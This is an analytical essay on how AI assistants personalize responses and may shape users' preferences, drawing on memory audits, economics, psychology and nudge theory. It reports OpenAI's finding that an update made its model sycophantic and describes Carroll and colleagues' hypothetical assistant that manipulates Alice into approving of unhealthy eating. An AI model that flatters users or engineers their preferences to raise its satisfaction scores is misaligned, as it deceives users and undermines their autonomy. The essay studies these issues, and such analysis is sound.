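# Distinguishing legitimate personalization from preference shaping in AI assistants

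## What is the difference between adapting to a person and changing what they want?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to requests in ordinary language. Personalization means changing an assistant's behaviour for one user based on what it knows or infers about that user. For example, a doctor and a ten-year-old who ask about asthma can get different answers, and a vegetarian who asks for dinner ideas can get meatless ones. Preference shaping means making a person's preferences different from what they would have been without the system, whether or not anyone intends it. The two are harder to tell apart in practice than by definition, because the same series of helpful answers can do both. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, so even a slight effect on what each user wants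 would reach a great many people.

Personalization also differs from personality. *Concepts in AI Governance*, an issue brief from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reserves "personality" for human-like traits such as humour or scepticism, which an assistant can show to everyone without any data about them. An assistant that is warm to everyone has a personality, while one that becomes warm because it has stored a note about the user's divorce is personalizing.

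### How assistants adapt

*It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes the methods used to personalize AI assistants. The simplest is the prompt itself. If a user mentions living in Chicago's Wicker Park, the assistant suggests restaurants near there. Users can also write standing instructions about tone, style or background, which the provider's software attaches to every conversation. With long-term memory, software saves facts or summaries from one conversation and inserts the relevant ones into the model's input in a later one. The underlying model stays the same but receives a longer prompt, part of which the user did not write.

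Providers can also build a profile by inference. A second program summarizes the user's behaviour, such as which corrections they make and which subjects they return to, sometimes into a long string of numbers. Sampson and Bogen point out that it is then hard to tell which characteristics the profile captures, let alone give the user control over them. *UPSHIFT* (2026) describes a recent method of this sort. It takes the moments when a user asks for something different, such as "make it shorter" or "show the derivation", and computes from them a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The method relies on corrections rather than the user's own writing style because people who type terse questions do not necessarily want terse answers.

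Training on user feedback changes the model for everybody, so it is not personalization in the strict sense, but it still lets what people like in the moment shape how assistants behave. OpenAI said in 2025 that its April 25 update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. The company's early assessment was that this change and others, including one to memory, had each looked beneficial alone but may together have made the model more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users.

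These methods form a loop, which *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formalizes. An ordinary agent chooses an action $a_t$ given the situation $s_t$ and its internal state $h_t$. A personalized agent also uses $p_u$, a representation of user $u$'s preferences, so its rule for choosing is $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t, p_u)$. Its actions shape the next interaction, which supplies new data to refine the estimate of $p_u$. Xu and colleagues say the agent progressively aligns with its user. But $p_u$ has no time index. If the agent's earlier answers have changed what the user wants, the next estimate records the changed preference as the user's own.

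### What ChatGPT stores about its users

Memory is the part of personalization that outsiders can inspect most directly, because European data-protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 80 regular ChatGPT users, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, used that right to obtain their records and donated them to the researchers. The researchers found 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had written to its memory, spread across 65 of the 80 users.

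Only 84 of the entries, or 4%, followed a message containing a word such as "remember", "store" or "forget". ChatGPT created the other 96% unprompted. A keyword search will miss some requests ("from now on, answer in French"), so the true share of requested memories may be somewhat higher. But *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, a larger and quicker audit by Garimella, used a language model to label 12,112 memories from 766 users and found signs of an explicit request in only 0.6%.

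Dash and colleagues also found psychological information in 52% of the entries, though most of it is less intimate than the term suggests. Of these entries, 73% recorded desires, which include preferences, wishes and goals, while 14% recorded emotions and 11% beliefs. In Garimella's audit, about 65% of the memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. Some entries are more intimate, such as one quoted by Dash and colleagues that records a fear of failure over major career decisions.

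By the researchers' measure of word overlap, 84% of what ChatGPT stored was grounded in the user's history. But overlap is a weak test of meaning. When one user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That preference is a guess, since the user might have been buying a present for a nephew. When the researchers had a model judge whether each entry followed from the user's history, it rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported.

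OpenAI has since rebuilt the system. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of the new version, memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes. In April 2025 the company added "dreaming", a background process that curates memories from past chats. The 2026 version uses that process and keeps revising its picture of the user, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page, lists files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. Users can read and correct a summary, which the company acknowledges is incomplete. A continually revised synthesis is harder for researchers and users to audit than the discrete entries Dash and colleagues could count.

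The profile now also has a commercial use. Yildirim (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You* that OpenAI began introducing ads to ChatGPT in February 2026 and can use past chats and memories to choose ads for users who have enabled personalized advertising. OpenAI says the ads do not influence the answers.

### Why personalize at all

The argument for personalization starts from how developers train assistants. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a reward model learns to predict their picks, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A single reward model averages over everyone's preferences. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that the result suits an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of annotators like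 direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, training on the average produces a direct assistant that suits the 40% badly.

The problem grows with each additional trait. If three traits each split 60 to 40 and vary independently, a model tuned to the majority on all three matches only about 22% of people on every trait (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) identifies a similar problem in one standard training method, which can settle on behaviour that suits the most common preferences in the data and underperforms for other users. More data about people in general does not solve the problem. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), which trained a proactive assistant on simulated users and then tried it on real ones, concludes that learning from a population can identify the dimensions on which people differ,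 such as timing and communication style, but not what a given person prefers.

Gârbacea also cites gains of 15–30% for personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark that scores how well a model predicts what a particular user wrote or chose. Those gains show that a person's record helps predict what they will write or choose, but not that they want more of what is in it. For example, someone who asks terse questions may not want terse answers.

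The case for personalizing length, formality or technical depth is strong. Someone who prefers equations to analogies loses little by getting equations. Gârbacea extends the argument to political ideology, risk tolerance and moral outlook. She concedes that personalization risks filter bubbles, "value lock-in" and psychological manipulation, and proposes to contain these risks with safety limits that apply to every user. The extension is harder to justify, because an assistant that fits its answers to a person's moral outlook may also affect how firmly the person holds it.

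### Wants, goals, commitments and values

"Preference" here means any disposition to choose or value one thing over another. Preferences vary in depth. A passing want is for something in the moment, such as a burger tonight. A goal is an outcome that someone works towards over weeks or years, such as lower blood pressure. A commitment is a course that a person binds themselves to and expects to keep to even when they stop feeling like it. Values are the standards by which people judge their other preferences, for instance that health matters more than pleasure, or that nobody else should run one's life. These layers often conflict within one person, even in a single evening.

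The categories that developers and researchers use mostly don't correspond to these layers. OpenAI lists instructions ("don't bring up Stan again"), personal preferences or constraints ("I'm vegetarian") and implicit preferences, such as a San Francisco-area user's interest in local options. Xu and colleagues separate stated preferences from inferred ones, and preferences about how to communicate from preferences about particular topics. Such schemes help a system find and apply a preference but give little indication of its depth. For example, someone who says "I'm vegetarian" could be trying it for a month or following a religious duty.

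Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT mostly stores durable mental states, since desires and intentions dominate its psychological entries. But their category of desires includes both wishes and life aspirations. A wish can pass within a day, and the stored sentence may look the same as one recording a lasting aspiration.

### Serving, reinforcing, shifting and locking in

An assistant that acts on a preference can do four things to it. They differ in how the person's preferences compare with a baseline, which is how those preferences would have developed without the assistant's influence. The table's example is a user who has told her assistant that she is vegetarian.

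| The assistant | What happens to the preference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| serves it | It follows the course it would have taken anyway | The assistant suggests vegetarian dinners, and her views on meat develop as they would have done |
| reinforces it | It grows stronger than it would have | The assistant praises her choice with every recipe, and she becomes stricter |
| shifts it | It moves to a new place | The assistant keeps suggesting fish, and she comes to like it |
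| locks it in | It stays where it was, although she would have revised it | The assistant never mentions fish, and she never gets round to reconsidering |

A transcript is not always enough to determine whether an assistant is serving a person's preferences or locking them in. The assistant could suggest the same dinners in the same words either way. The difference depends on what the person would otherwise have come to want, which nobody observes.

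Lock-in is the easiest of the four to miss because it looks like loyalty to the user. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that a system that learns only from historical preferences gives all the weight to a person's past selves and none to their future ones. It draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences change people's values substantially, and warns that an AI that anchors users to their present values may prevent experiences that would help them grow. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A developer who fits the chatbot to Charlie's initial preferences can expect it to encourage those patterns, even if Charlie was bound to question them later.

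None of the four terms implies that a behavior is good or bad. For example, good teachers change what their pupils care about, and people sometimes ask a friend to hold them to a resolution.

### Alice and the fast food

Carroll and colleagues introduce a formal model of changing preferences with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard her earlier requests and help her order fast food.

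If the assistant places the order, it can claim to respect Alice's preferences, because she has as much authority over her meals now as she did when she wrote the instruction. She also has newer information; for example, her test results may have improved. And she has cancelled the instruction by saying so. If the assistant refused because of the old instruction, it would be overruling an adult's decision about her own dinner.

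Now suppose the assistant refuses. Alice foresaw evenings like this one when she told it to refuse unhealthy food. The instruction only matters when she asks for such food, so if the assistant drops it the first time she does, she might as well never have given it. On this view, refusing respects Alice because it honors a commitment she made when she was thinking about her health rather than her hunger.

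Distinguishing layers of preference clarifies the disagreement but doesn't resolve it. If tonight's request is a passing want, the commitment seems to outrank it. If Alice has revised the goal behind the commitment, the commitment no longer applies, and an assistant that keeps refusing holds her to a goal she has since changed. Her request could mean either. The assistant could ask her which it is, but she would be answering while hungry, so her answer might reflect the same passing want.

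Better memory does not remove the problem either. OpenAI's criteria for good memory include acting consistently with a stated preference "going forward" and staying current over time. The two criteria agree for a trip to Singapore, because a trip has an end date, but they conflict over Alice's instruction, which has none. The first is a reason to refuse the order, and the second is a reason to place it if a newer request counts as an update.

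Carroll and colleagues also give a second version, in which the assistant plays a larger part in the change. Its developers have trained it to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and in training it has learned that soothing her worries about health raises her satisfaction more than continually encouraging good habits does. So it soothes her and supports her unhealthy eating. She ends up content and endorses what the assistant did, though the earlier Alice would have been horrified. Whereas in the first version Alice changed her request and the assistant had to decide which Alice to follow, here it has helped to produce the Alice who approves of it. Her approval is therefore poor evidence that it served her.

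## Do people have stable preferences for an assistant to serve?

If we say that an assistant soothed Alice into wanting fast food, we assume she already had preferences definite enough to be changed. Economists long took everyone's preferences as given and studied how people pursue them with limited money and time. Critics have attacked that assumption since at least the 1970s, and in some psychology experiments people seem to have no settled preference until someone asks for one.

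### Fixed tastes and changing prices

Stigler and Becker (1977) offer a bold defence of stable preferences in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposing that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much from person to person. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They therefore argue that economists should explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices or incomes, never by changes in tastes.

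Music looks like a counterexample, since people who hear a lot of good music often come to want more of it. Stigler and Becker respond by redefining what tastes are for. On their account people don't want concert tickets as such. They want music appreciation, which they produce for themselves out of time and skill:

$$M = M(t, S)$$

Here $M$ is the amount of appreciation, $t$ is the time spent listening, and $S$ is the skill built up by past listening, which Stigler and Becker call consumption capital. A practised listener needs less time to get the same amount of appreciation, so she consumes more of it, although her taste for appreciation relative to everything else has stayed the same.

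Heroin use runs down the capital. The user wants euphoria, and each dose means he will need more heroin to produce the same euphoria later. If the amount of euphoria he seeks hardly falls as this happens, he takes more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria. Stigler and Becker treat advertising similarly. An advertisement gives consumers knowledge, "whether real or fancied", about what a product will do for them. Someone who believes that a certain car confers prestige gets more prestige per dollar, at least in her own mind, so she buys it.

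Stigler and Becker concede that nobody can prove their thesis directly. They defend it as a working rule, arguing that economists who blame a change in tastes stop looking for an explanation. That is a fair argument about how to do research, but it is little reassurance about assistants. The tastes they hold fixed are for things like appreciation, euphoria and social distinction. ChatGPT's memory holds entries such as "User likes Nirvana", and they would expect preferences that specific to change all the time. If an assistant spends a year introducing someone to jazz, they would say she has acquired a skill and their critics would call it a taste, but either way she now chooses differently than she would have. They even count a false belief planted by an advertiser as a kind of price cut, so fixed tastes are compatible with a good deal of manipulation.

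### Preferences that institutions form

Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, takes the opposite view, arguing that markets and other economic institutions help to form people's preferences. A preference is endogenous if it comes partly from the institutions or choices that are supposed to serve it. Bowles uses "preference" broadly, for any lasting reason for behaviour, including values, habits and commitments as well as tastes. In his account, institutions frame the choices people face and affect whether people act for a reward or for the satisfaction of doing something well. They also determine which norms benefit people in repeated dealings and which tasks people do all day, and they influence how children are brought up.

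Bowles cites an experiment, reported by Breer and Locke in 1965, in which less than four hours of working on assigned tasks changed people's attitudes on subjects that nobody had mentioned to them, including abstract values about the individual and society. He also cites Edgerton's comparison of farming and herding peoples. Farmers in mainly herding tribes valued independence almost twice as much as farmers in mainly farming tribes, so the surrounding economy seemed to matter as well as a person's own work.

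Bowles distinguishes a change in preference from a change in circumstances. Suppose a delivery app discounts salads and a customer starts ordering them. If she stops when the discount ends, only her incentives changed. If she also starts choosing salad at her sister's house, her preference has changed, because she has a new reason for choosing salad that doesn't depend on the discount. An assistant's influence can be tested the same way, by checking whether the change in the user persists outside the conversation.

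Bowles admits that little of the evidence for these effects would convince a confirmed sceptic, and that researchers know little about how long such changes last once people leave the setting that produced them. But he points out in a footnote that Becker himself complained in 1995 that government payments to the poor corrupt the values passed on to children, which is hard to reconcile with fixed tastes. The idea has also gained ground. Kranton (2017), reviewing a later book by Bowles in *The Devil is in the Details*, wrote that economists had "(almost) caught up" with him.

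Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, add a further possibility, that people partly choose their preferences. In their model a person adopts a worldview, which then colours how she judges her experiences. In a simple case from the appendix, Bernheim and colleagues represent a worldview by a number between 0 and 1. Someone whose present worldview is $\alpha$ picks a new one, $\alpha'$, to maximize

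$$(1-\lambda)\,U(\alpha', z(\alpha')) + \lambda\,U(\alpha, z(\alpha'))$$

The term $z(\alpha')$ is what she would do if she held the new worldview. $U(\alpha', z(\alpha'))$ is how good that action would seem to her then, and $U(\alpha, z(\alpha'))$ is how good it seems to her now. The weight $\lambda$ measures how much she defers to her present outlook.

Suppose a woman who prizes free time is deciding whether to become more ambitious, which would mean long hours at work. She now rates that life 2 out of 10 and staying as she is 6, but once ambitious she would rate the ambitious life 9. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the ambitious outlook scores 5.5, which is below 6, so she keeps her present outlook. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, it scores 7.6 and she changes.

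Preferences chosen in this way are still open to outside influence. The 9 is a forecast of how a life she has never led would feel, and a friend, an employer or an assistant could raise it by describing that life warmly. In the appendix's simple case, the best choice is always at one end of the scale, so a small push near the tipping point could move someone to the opposite end.

### Sour grapes

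Economists commonly judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, but this measure can fail when the policy also changes those preferences. Suppose a government could either build dense cities or spread people across the countryside, and people would come to love whichever way of life they grew up with. Each plan would best satisfy the preferences it produced, so we can't tell which is better by counting satisfied preferences.

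The philosopher Jon Elster gave the best-known version of the problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). A fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour and stops wanting them. If welfare means having what one wants, a fence that keeps the fox from the grapes does it no harm. But the fox stopped wanting the grapes because of the fence, so its contentment can hardly justify the fence. Philosophers call a preference that has adjusted to fit the available options an adaptive preference. The worry is greatest for people who have had few options for a long time, such as women who have never been offered an education and say they don't want one.

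Elster did not condemn every adjustment to circumstances. He distinguished the fox's change of heart, which happens without its noticing, from learning and from character planning, in which a person deliberately tries to want only what she can have. One way to tell the fox's change of heart from learning is to make the option available again. The fox would probably want the grapes once it could reach them, but someone who had eaten them and found them sour would still refuse.

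In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) applies the same concern to AI, arguing that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create, intensify or narrow. This is why Alice's satisfaction rises in the second version of her story. The vegetarian whose assistant never mentions fish is an example of narrowing, which is closer to the fox's case.

### How far people make up preferences on the spot

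Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews evidence that people often lack definite preferences. The worry about endogenous preferences assumes that people do have them once institutions have formed them. Slovic borrows the story of a baseball umpire who says of pitches that "they ain't nothing till I call them". On this view, people often form a preference when someone asks for it.

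His main evidence is preference reversal, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated in places including a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet wins nine chips on average. Gamblers split about evenly when asked to choose between them. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they put the higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% set a higher price on the long shot.

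Slovic explains these reversals by suggesting that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust enough for the odds. When he and his colleagues replaced cash prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, which are harder to translate into a price, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding, tested thirteen possible objections to it, and still found reversals. Other economists eventually eliminated them in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and faced heavy penalties for inconsistency. Few users of an assistant face such penalties. An assistant that learns from a user's ratings may therefore infer different preferences from one that learns from her choices between two answers, without either inference being wrong.

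*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) tested whether an irrelevant number could set what people would pay. Fifty-five business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, they said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, which is in effect random, and then named the most they would pay. A random device could make either answer binding, so the students had a reason to answer honestly. For the keyboard, students with digits in the top fifth offered $56 on average, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

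The students may not have known what a keyboard was worth, so Ariely and colleagues also tested something people could experience before pricing it. They had 132 people listen to an unpleasant 30-second noise and then say how much money they would need to hear it again for various lengths of time. People who had first considered hearing it for 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 cents for those who had first considered 10 cents. But this result may be fragile, because when Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), they found a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

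One result in the original study suggests that people do have some preferences an assistant can serve. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. They had a firm ranking of similar goods, though only a vague idea of what each was worth in dollars.

Choosing can also change what people like. In a 1956 experiment by the psychologist Jack Brehm, women rated household appliances, chose one of two to keep, and rated them all again. Ratings rose for the chosen appliance and fell for the rejected one. *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) pointed out that some of this would happen even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are noisy, and a choice gives extra information about which item the person liked better all along, so later ratings will tend to agree with it. *Choice Changes Preferences,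 Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled experiments designed to remove this artefact and still found an effect. According to *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), which reviews research on changing preferences, choices alter preferences most often when those preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. People are also likely to ask an assistant what to pick in those cases.

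### How long preferences last

Outside the laboratory, some preferences last for decades. *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow, 2012) combined the grocery purchases of about 38,000 American households with records of where their members had lived. Popular brands differ by region, so the researchers could measure how people's purchases changed when they moved. Migrants closed about 60% of the gap between the buying habits of their old and new regions almost at once, presumably because the shops in the new region had different prices and stock. Half of the remaining gap was still there 20 years later.

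This is evidence that preferences are both stable and endogenous. The migrants' loyalties lasted, but they came from the brands that had been popular where the migrants used to live. The buying records are consistent with both Stigler and Becker's view of the loyalty as consumption capital and Bowles's view of it as a learned preference. A long purchase history is therefore a good guide to what someone will buy next, but it reveals little about whether she would have liked another brand just as much.

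Basic values also change slowly. Kanwal and Tran report that people in many cultures organize their values around a small set of shared themes, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and found that people who cared more than most about a value such as security at the start usually still did at the end.

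Values change over longer periods. Kanwal and Tran cite surveys in which generations' values differ with how economically secure their early years were, and studies in which people care more about close relationships as they age. Breer and Locke's experiment seems to show values changing within four hours, but a shift measured straight after a task may fade within a week. The evidence fits the view that lasting changes in values are hard to produce, even though questionnaire answers are easy to shift.

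### Is there a true preference underneath?

Many behavioural economists accept that people's choices are inconsistent but hold that their underlying preferences are consistent. They treat the inconsistencies as mistakes, and a person's true preferences as the ones she would act on if she had full information, paid attention, reasoned well and had complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the attempt to recover them "preference purification". The idea supports the claim that a nudge, a small change in how options are presented, can make people better off by their own standards. It would also suit an AI assistant well, because the assistant could study a user's erratic requests and serve the steady preferences behind them.

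Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that nobody has shown that such preferences exist. They say that purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Economists have much evidence about the shell but have only assumed that the agent exists.

Their main argument uses the example of a cafeteria where Joe takes the cake when it is at the front of the counter and the fruit when the fruit is. To find his true preference, we can imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows everything about how the cake will taste and what the fruit will do for his health. He may still be unable to rank them, because nothing in logic or economics fixes how much pleasure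 is worth how much health. If he can't, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front, as Joe does. Requiring a rational person to have a ranking would force SuperReasoner to invent one, and we would learn nothing about Joe from it.

Infante and colleagues make a similar point with real experiments. In one, students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and cash valued the mug at $3.12. This gap doesn't show which figure is mistaken, even if it looks irrational. In another, office workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. They picked unhealthy snacks more often in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, than after lunch. The result doesn't show that the after-lunch choice was their true preference. Alice's healthy instruction and fast-food order may likewise each reflect the state she was in at the time.

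They do allow that some choices are clearly mistakes. For example, some households pay more than they need to for identical energy because the tariffs are confusing. We can safely assume that these households would rather pay less, and ranking the tariffs by price doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, but there is no such ranking for a choice between cake and fruit.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Defenders of purification can then treat purified preferences as a coherent version of the attitudes a person has, without claiming that a hidden part of her mind already holds them. This answers the psychological objection, but it leaves open which coherent version to use. A person would be coherent whether she always valued the mug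 at $7.12 or always valued it at $3.12.

More data alone won't settle the matter. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer who sees only behaviour can't work out both what a person wants and how rational she is without making value judgements. If Alice orders a burger every Friday, she may want burgers and be good at getting them, or she may want to be healthy and have weak self-control. Her orders are the same in both cases, so seeing more of them would not help the observer tell which is true.

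Asking what Alice would want after calm reflection doesn't avoid the choice either, because it favours the preferences she has when calm. Franklin and colleagues observe that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Whether Alice's reflective preferences should take priority depends in part on her meta-preferences, which are her preferences about which preferences to have.

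### What can count as a stable interest

An assistant does not need people to have a complete hidden ranking of preferences if "stable" is defined less strictly. The reasonable standard for a stable interest differs between passing wants, goals, commitments and values.

The stable part of a passing want is the pattern of when it occurs. Alice's appetite for fast food may come and go, but if it comes when she is tired and hungry, that regularity is a fact about her that an assistant can use. Rankings of similar things are also fairly dependable, as the students' wines and keyboards suggest, but strength of feeling is much less so. It is therefore safer for an assistant's memory to record "prefers thrillers to romances" than "loves thrillers", and "ordered a burger on Friday evening" than "likes burgers".

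Goals give an assistant something more stable to serve. Research that Kanwal and Tran review finds that people often keep a goal while switching freely between ways of reaching it. If Alice wants lower blood pressure, she may not mind whether she gets there by walking or by eating less salt. A goal can also supply the standard that Joe's cafeteria lacks. An assistant that tells Alice her favourite soup is full of salt is correcting a mistake by a standard she chose, much as it would by pointing out a cheaper tariff for the same electricity. But it has no such standard for deciding how much good soup she should give up for her health.

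A commitment, by contrast, is stable because the person has decided to keep it. Kanwal and Tran's closest category is identity, which includes the plans and standards people follow in trying to live as who they think they are. A vegetarian who craves bacon is still a vegetarian, so a record of her cravings is weak evidence against her commitment. But she can decide to end it, and an assistant that treats two years of meatless orders as proof of what she wants today mistakes a habit for a decision. It would do better to record the reason she gave and the date, because she would need both to reconsider.

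Values are the most lasting, but they determine the least about particular choices. Someone who cares about benevolence and security may vote for either party, eat meat or not, and save or give away her money. An assistant that reasons from her values to a particular dinner, career or candidate has to supply the missing steps itself. She hasn't taken those steps, even if they are sensible, and if the assistant then records the result as her preference, it is doing what SuperReasoner would have had to do for Joe.

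## What do nudges and dark patterns show about acceptable influence?

If people settle many of their preferences only while choosing, then whoever arranges the options has some influence over what they choose. Researchers have studied this influence most closely in nudges and dark patterns. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters choices without removing any option or significantly changing its cost. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users towards choices that benefit the provider and harm users. The same device can be either, as when a pre-ticked box enrols people in a good pension or in an overpriced insurance policy.

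### How a default works

The best-known nudge is the default, the option people get if they do nothing. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that began to enrol new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they opted out. Under this rule 86% of new employees took part, compared with 49% of similar employees hired shortly before, who had to sign up themselves.

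Defaults can influence people without requiring them to believe anything false. They work partly because opting out takes a little effort, which people put off. People may also read the default as advice from whoever chose it, or come to think of it as something they already own and would lose by switching.

The company's default also specified a contribution of 3% of pay and a conservative fund. Many new employees kept both, although few earlier employees had picked that combination. The default helped people save, as many had presumably intended, but it also determined how much they saved, which they may never have thought about.

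### Better off, "as judged by themselves"

In *Nudge* (2008), the book that made the idea famous, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) illustrates this test with invented cases, including Edna, a professor who thinks her university's retirement plan is a terrific idea but has never got round to joining. She is glad when the university makes enrolment automatic. The default passes the test because she already wanted the outcome. Sunstein compares nudges like this to a GPS device, which picks the route to a destination the driver has chosen.

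The test runs into trouble when the nudge changes the person who does the judging. Sunstein's example is Jonathan, who likes making phone calls while he drives. A set of vivid warnings leads him to stop, and afterwards he can't imagine why anyone would do it. Suppose we had asked him to rate his commute out of 10 at both times:

| When we ask Jonathan | Commute with calls | Commute without calls | His verdict on the warnings |
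|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warnings | 7 | 5 | They would make him worse off by 2 |
| After the warnings | 3 | 6 | They have made him better off by 3 |

Both verdicts are his own, so "as judged by themselves" gives no way to choose between them. The later verdict seems obviously right only because phone calls while driving cause crashes, which is true whether or not he approves of the warnings. If an advertiser had persuaded a cautious driver that such calls are harmless, that driver might have been just as glad to have changed his mind.

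Some people have no preference before they are nudged. In one example, Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it to the alternatives. If the employer had instead enrolled her in an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have preferred that one. Each default passes the test once it has shaped her preference. Sunstein accepts this, and says that planners must then assess directly which plan would improve her welfare, or look at what well-informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. Either method may be sensible, but both replace Mary's judgement with somebody else's.

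Sunstein maintains that the test still rules out some nudges. If a cafeteria moves the salads to the front and a customer eats one and dislikes it, the nudge fails the test. But a nudge that changes what people like as well as what they do will pass, so the test favors more thorough influence. Sunstein himself recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero comes to love Big Brother.

### Objections and replies

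The economist Robert Sugden doubts that nudges change preferences at all. He prefers to say that preferences depend on context and that a nudge changes the context. In another of Sunstein's examples, Thomas is unsure about an operation. His doctor can talk him into it by stressing what he would lose without it, or out of it by stressing what he would lose by having it, and Sunstein supposes that Thomas will be happy either way. Sugden points out that Thomas might look at a medical website with the opposite emphasis just before the operation and wish he had refused. If Thomas's judgement varies with the framing, the doctor cannot use it to decide which framing to choose.

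This disagreement is partly empirical. If Thomas keeps his new view after seeing the website, the doctor has changed Thomas's preference. If his view reverses, Sugden's description fits better. Thomas's satisfaction in the doctor's office is weak evidence either way.

Sunstein and Sugden agree that the test works for people who admit to a self-control problem, such as a smoker who wants to quit, but they disagree about how common such people are. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70% said they had an issue of self-control. Sugden objects that the question covered every area of life and problems of any size, and that it began "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He would rather count people who use tools to restrain themselves. His example is a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, where a "panic button" locked about 3,000 accounts a week. That is roughly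 0.1% of users a week, or at most 6% over a year. Some gamblers who want to stop may lack the resolve to press the button, so the figure could be too low. Still, by Sugden's standard, Alice's instruction to refuse her requests for fast food is better evidence that she wants help than a survey answer.

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch raise a different objection in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010). They accept that a nudge leaves options open, but argue that it can reduce people's control over how they weigh those options. Nudges, they write, "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing" (quoted in Gingerich, *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*, 2015). They think attempts to undermine that control threaten liberty, in a broad sense, as much as open coercion does. Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, uses their essay to explain why people may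 dislike a nudge even when they know it leaves them free. The explanation distinguishes freedom, which concerns the options people have, from autonomy, which concerns whether the choice among those options is really theirs.

Sunstein replies in *Misconceptions about nudges* that nudges preserve people's capacity to choose and that many strengthen it. Calorie labels and safety warnings, for instance, give people more to reason with. This is a good answer for labels but less convincing for a cafeteria layout, which works best on customers who aren't thinking about it. Hausman and Welch never denied that these customers can still walk past the salads.

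Hausman (2022) argues in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that purified preferences can't be the standard for judging a nudge either, because people construct preferences as they choose. The planner then needs some other account of what a good choice is.

### Sunstein's choice engines

Sunstein has since extended his argument to AI. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), he proposes "choice engines", AI systems that help people choose among products or plans by making up for missing information and common biases. Someone shopping for a car, for example, might look at the price and ignore the cost of fuel. The Regulatory Review's *Harnessing AI to Combat Climate Change* describes how an engine could take fuel costs into account and suggest a particular car, such as a fairly efficient petrol model for a buyer with no interest in an electric one.

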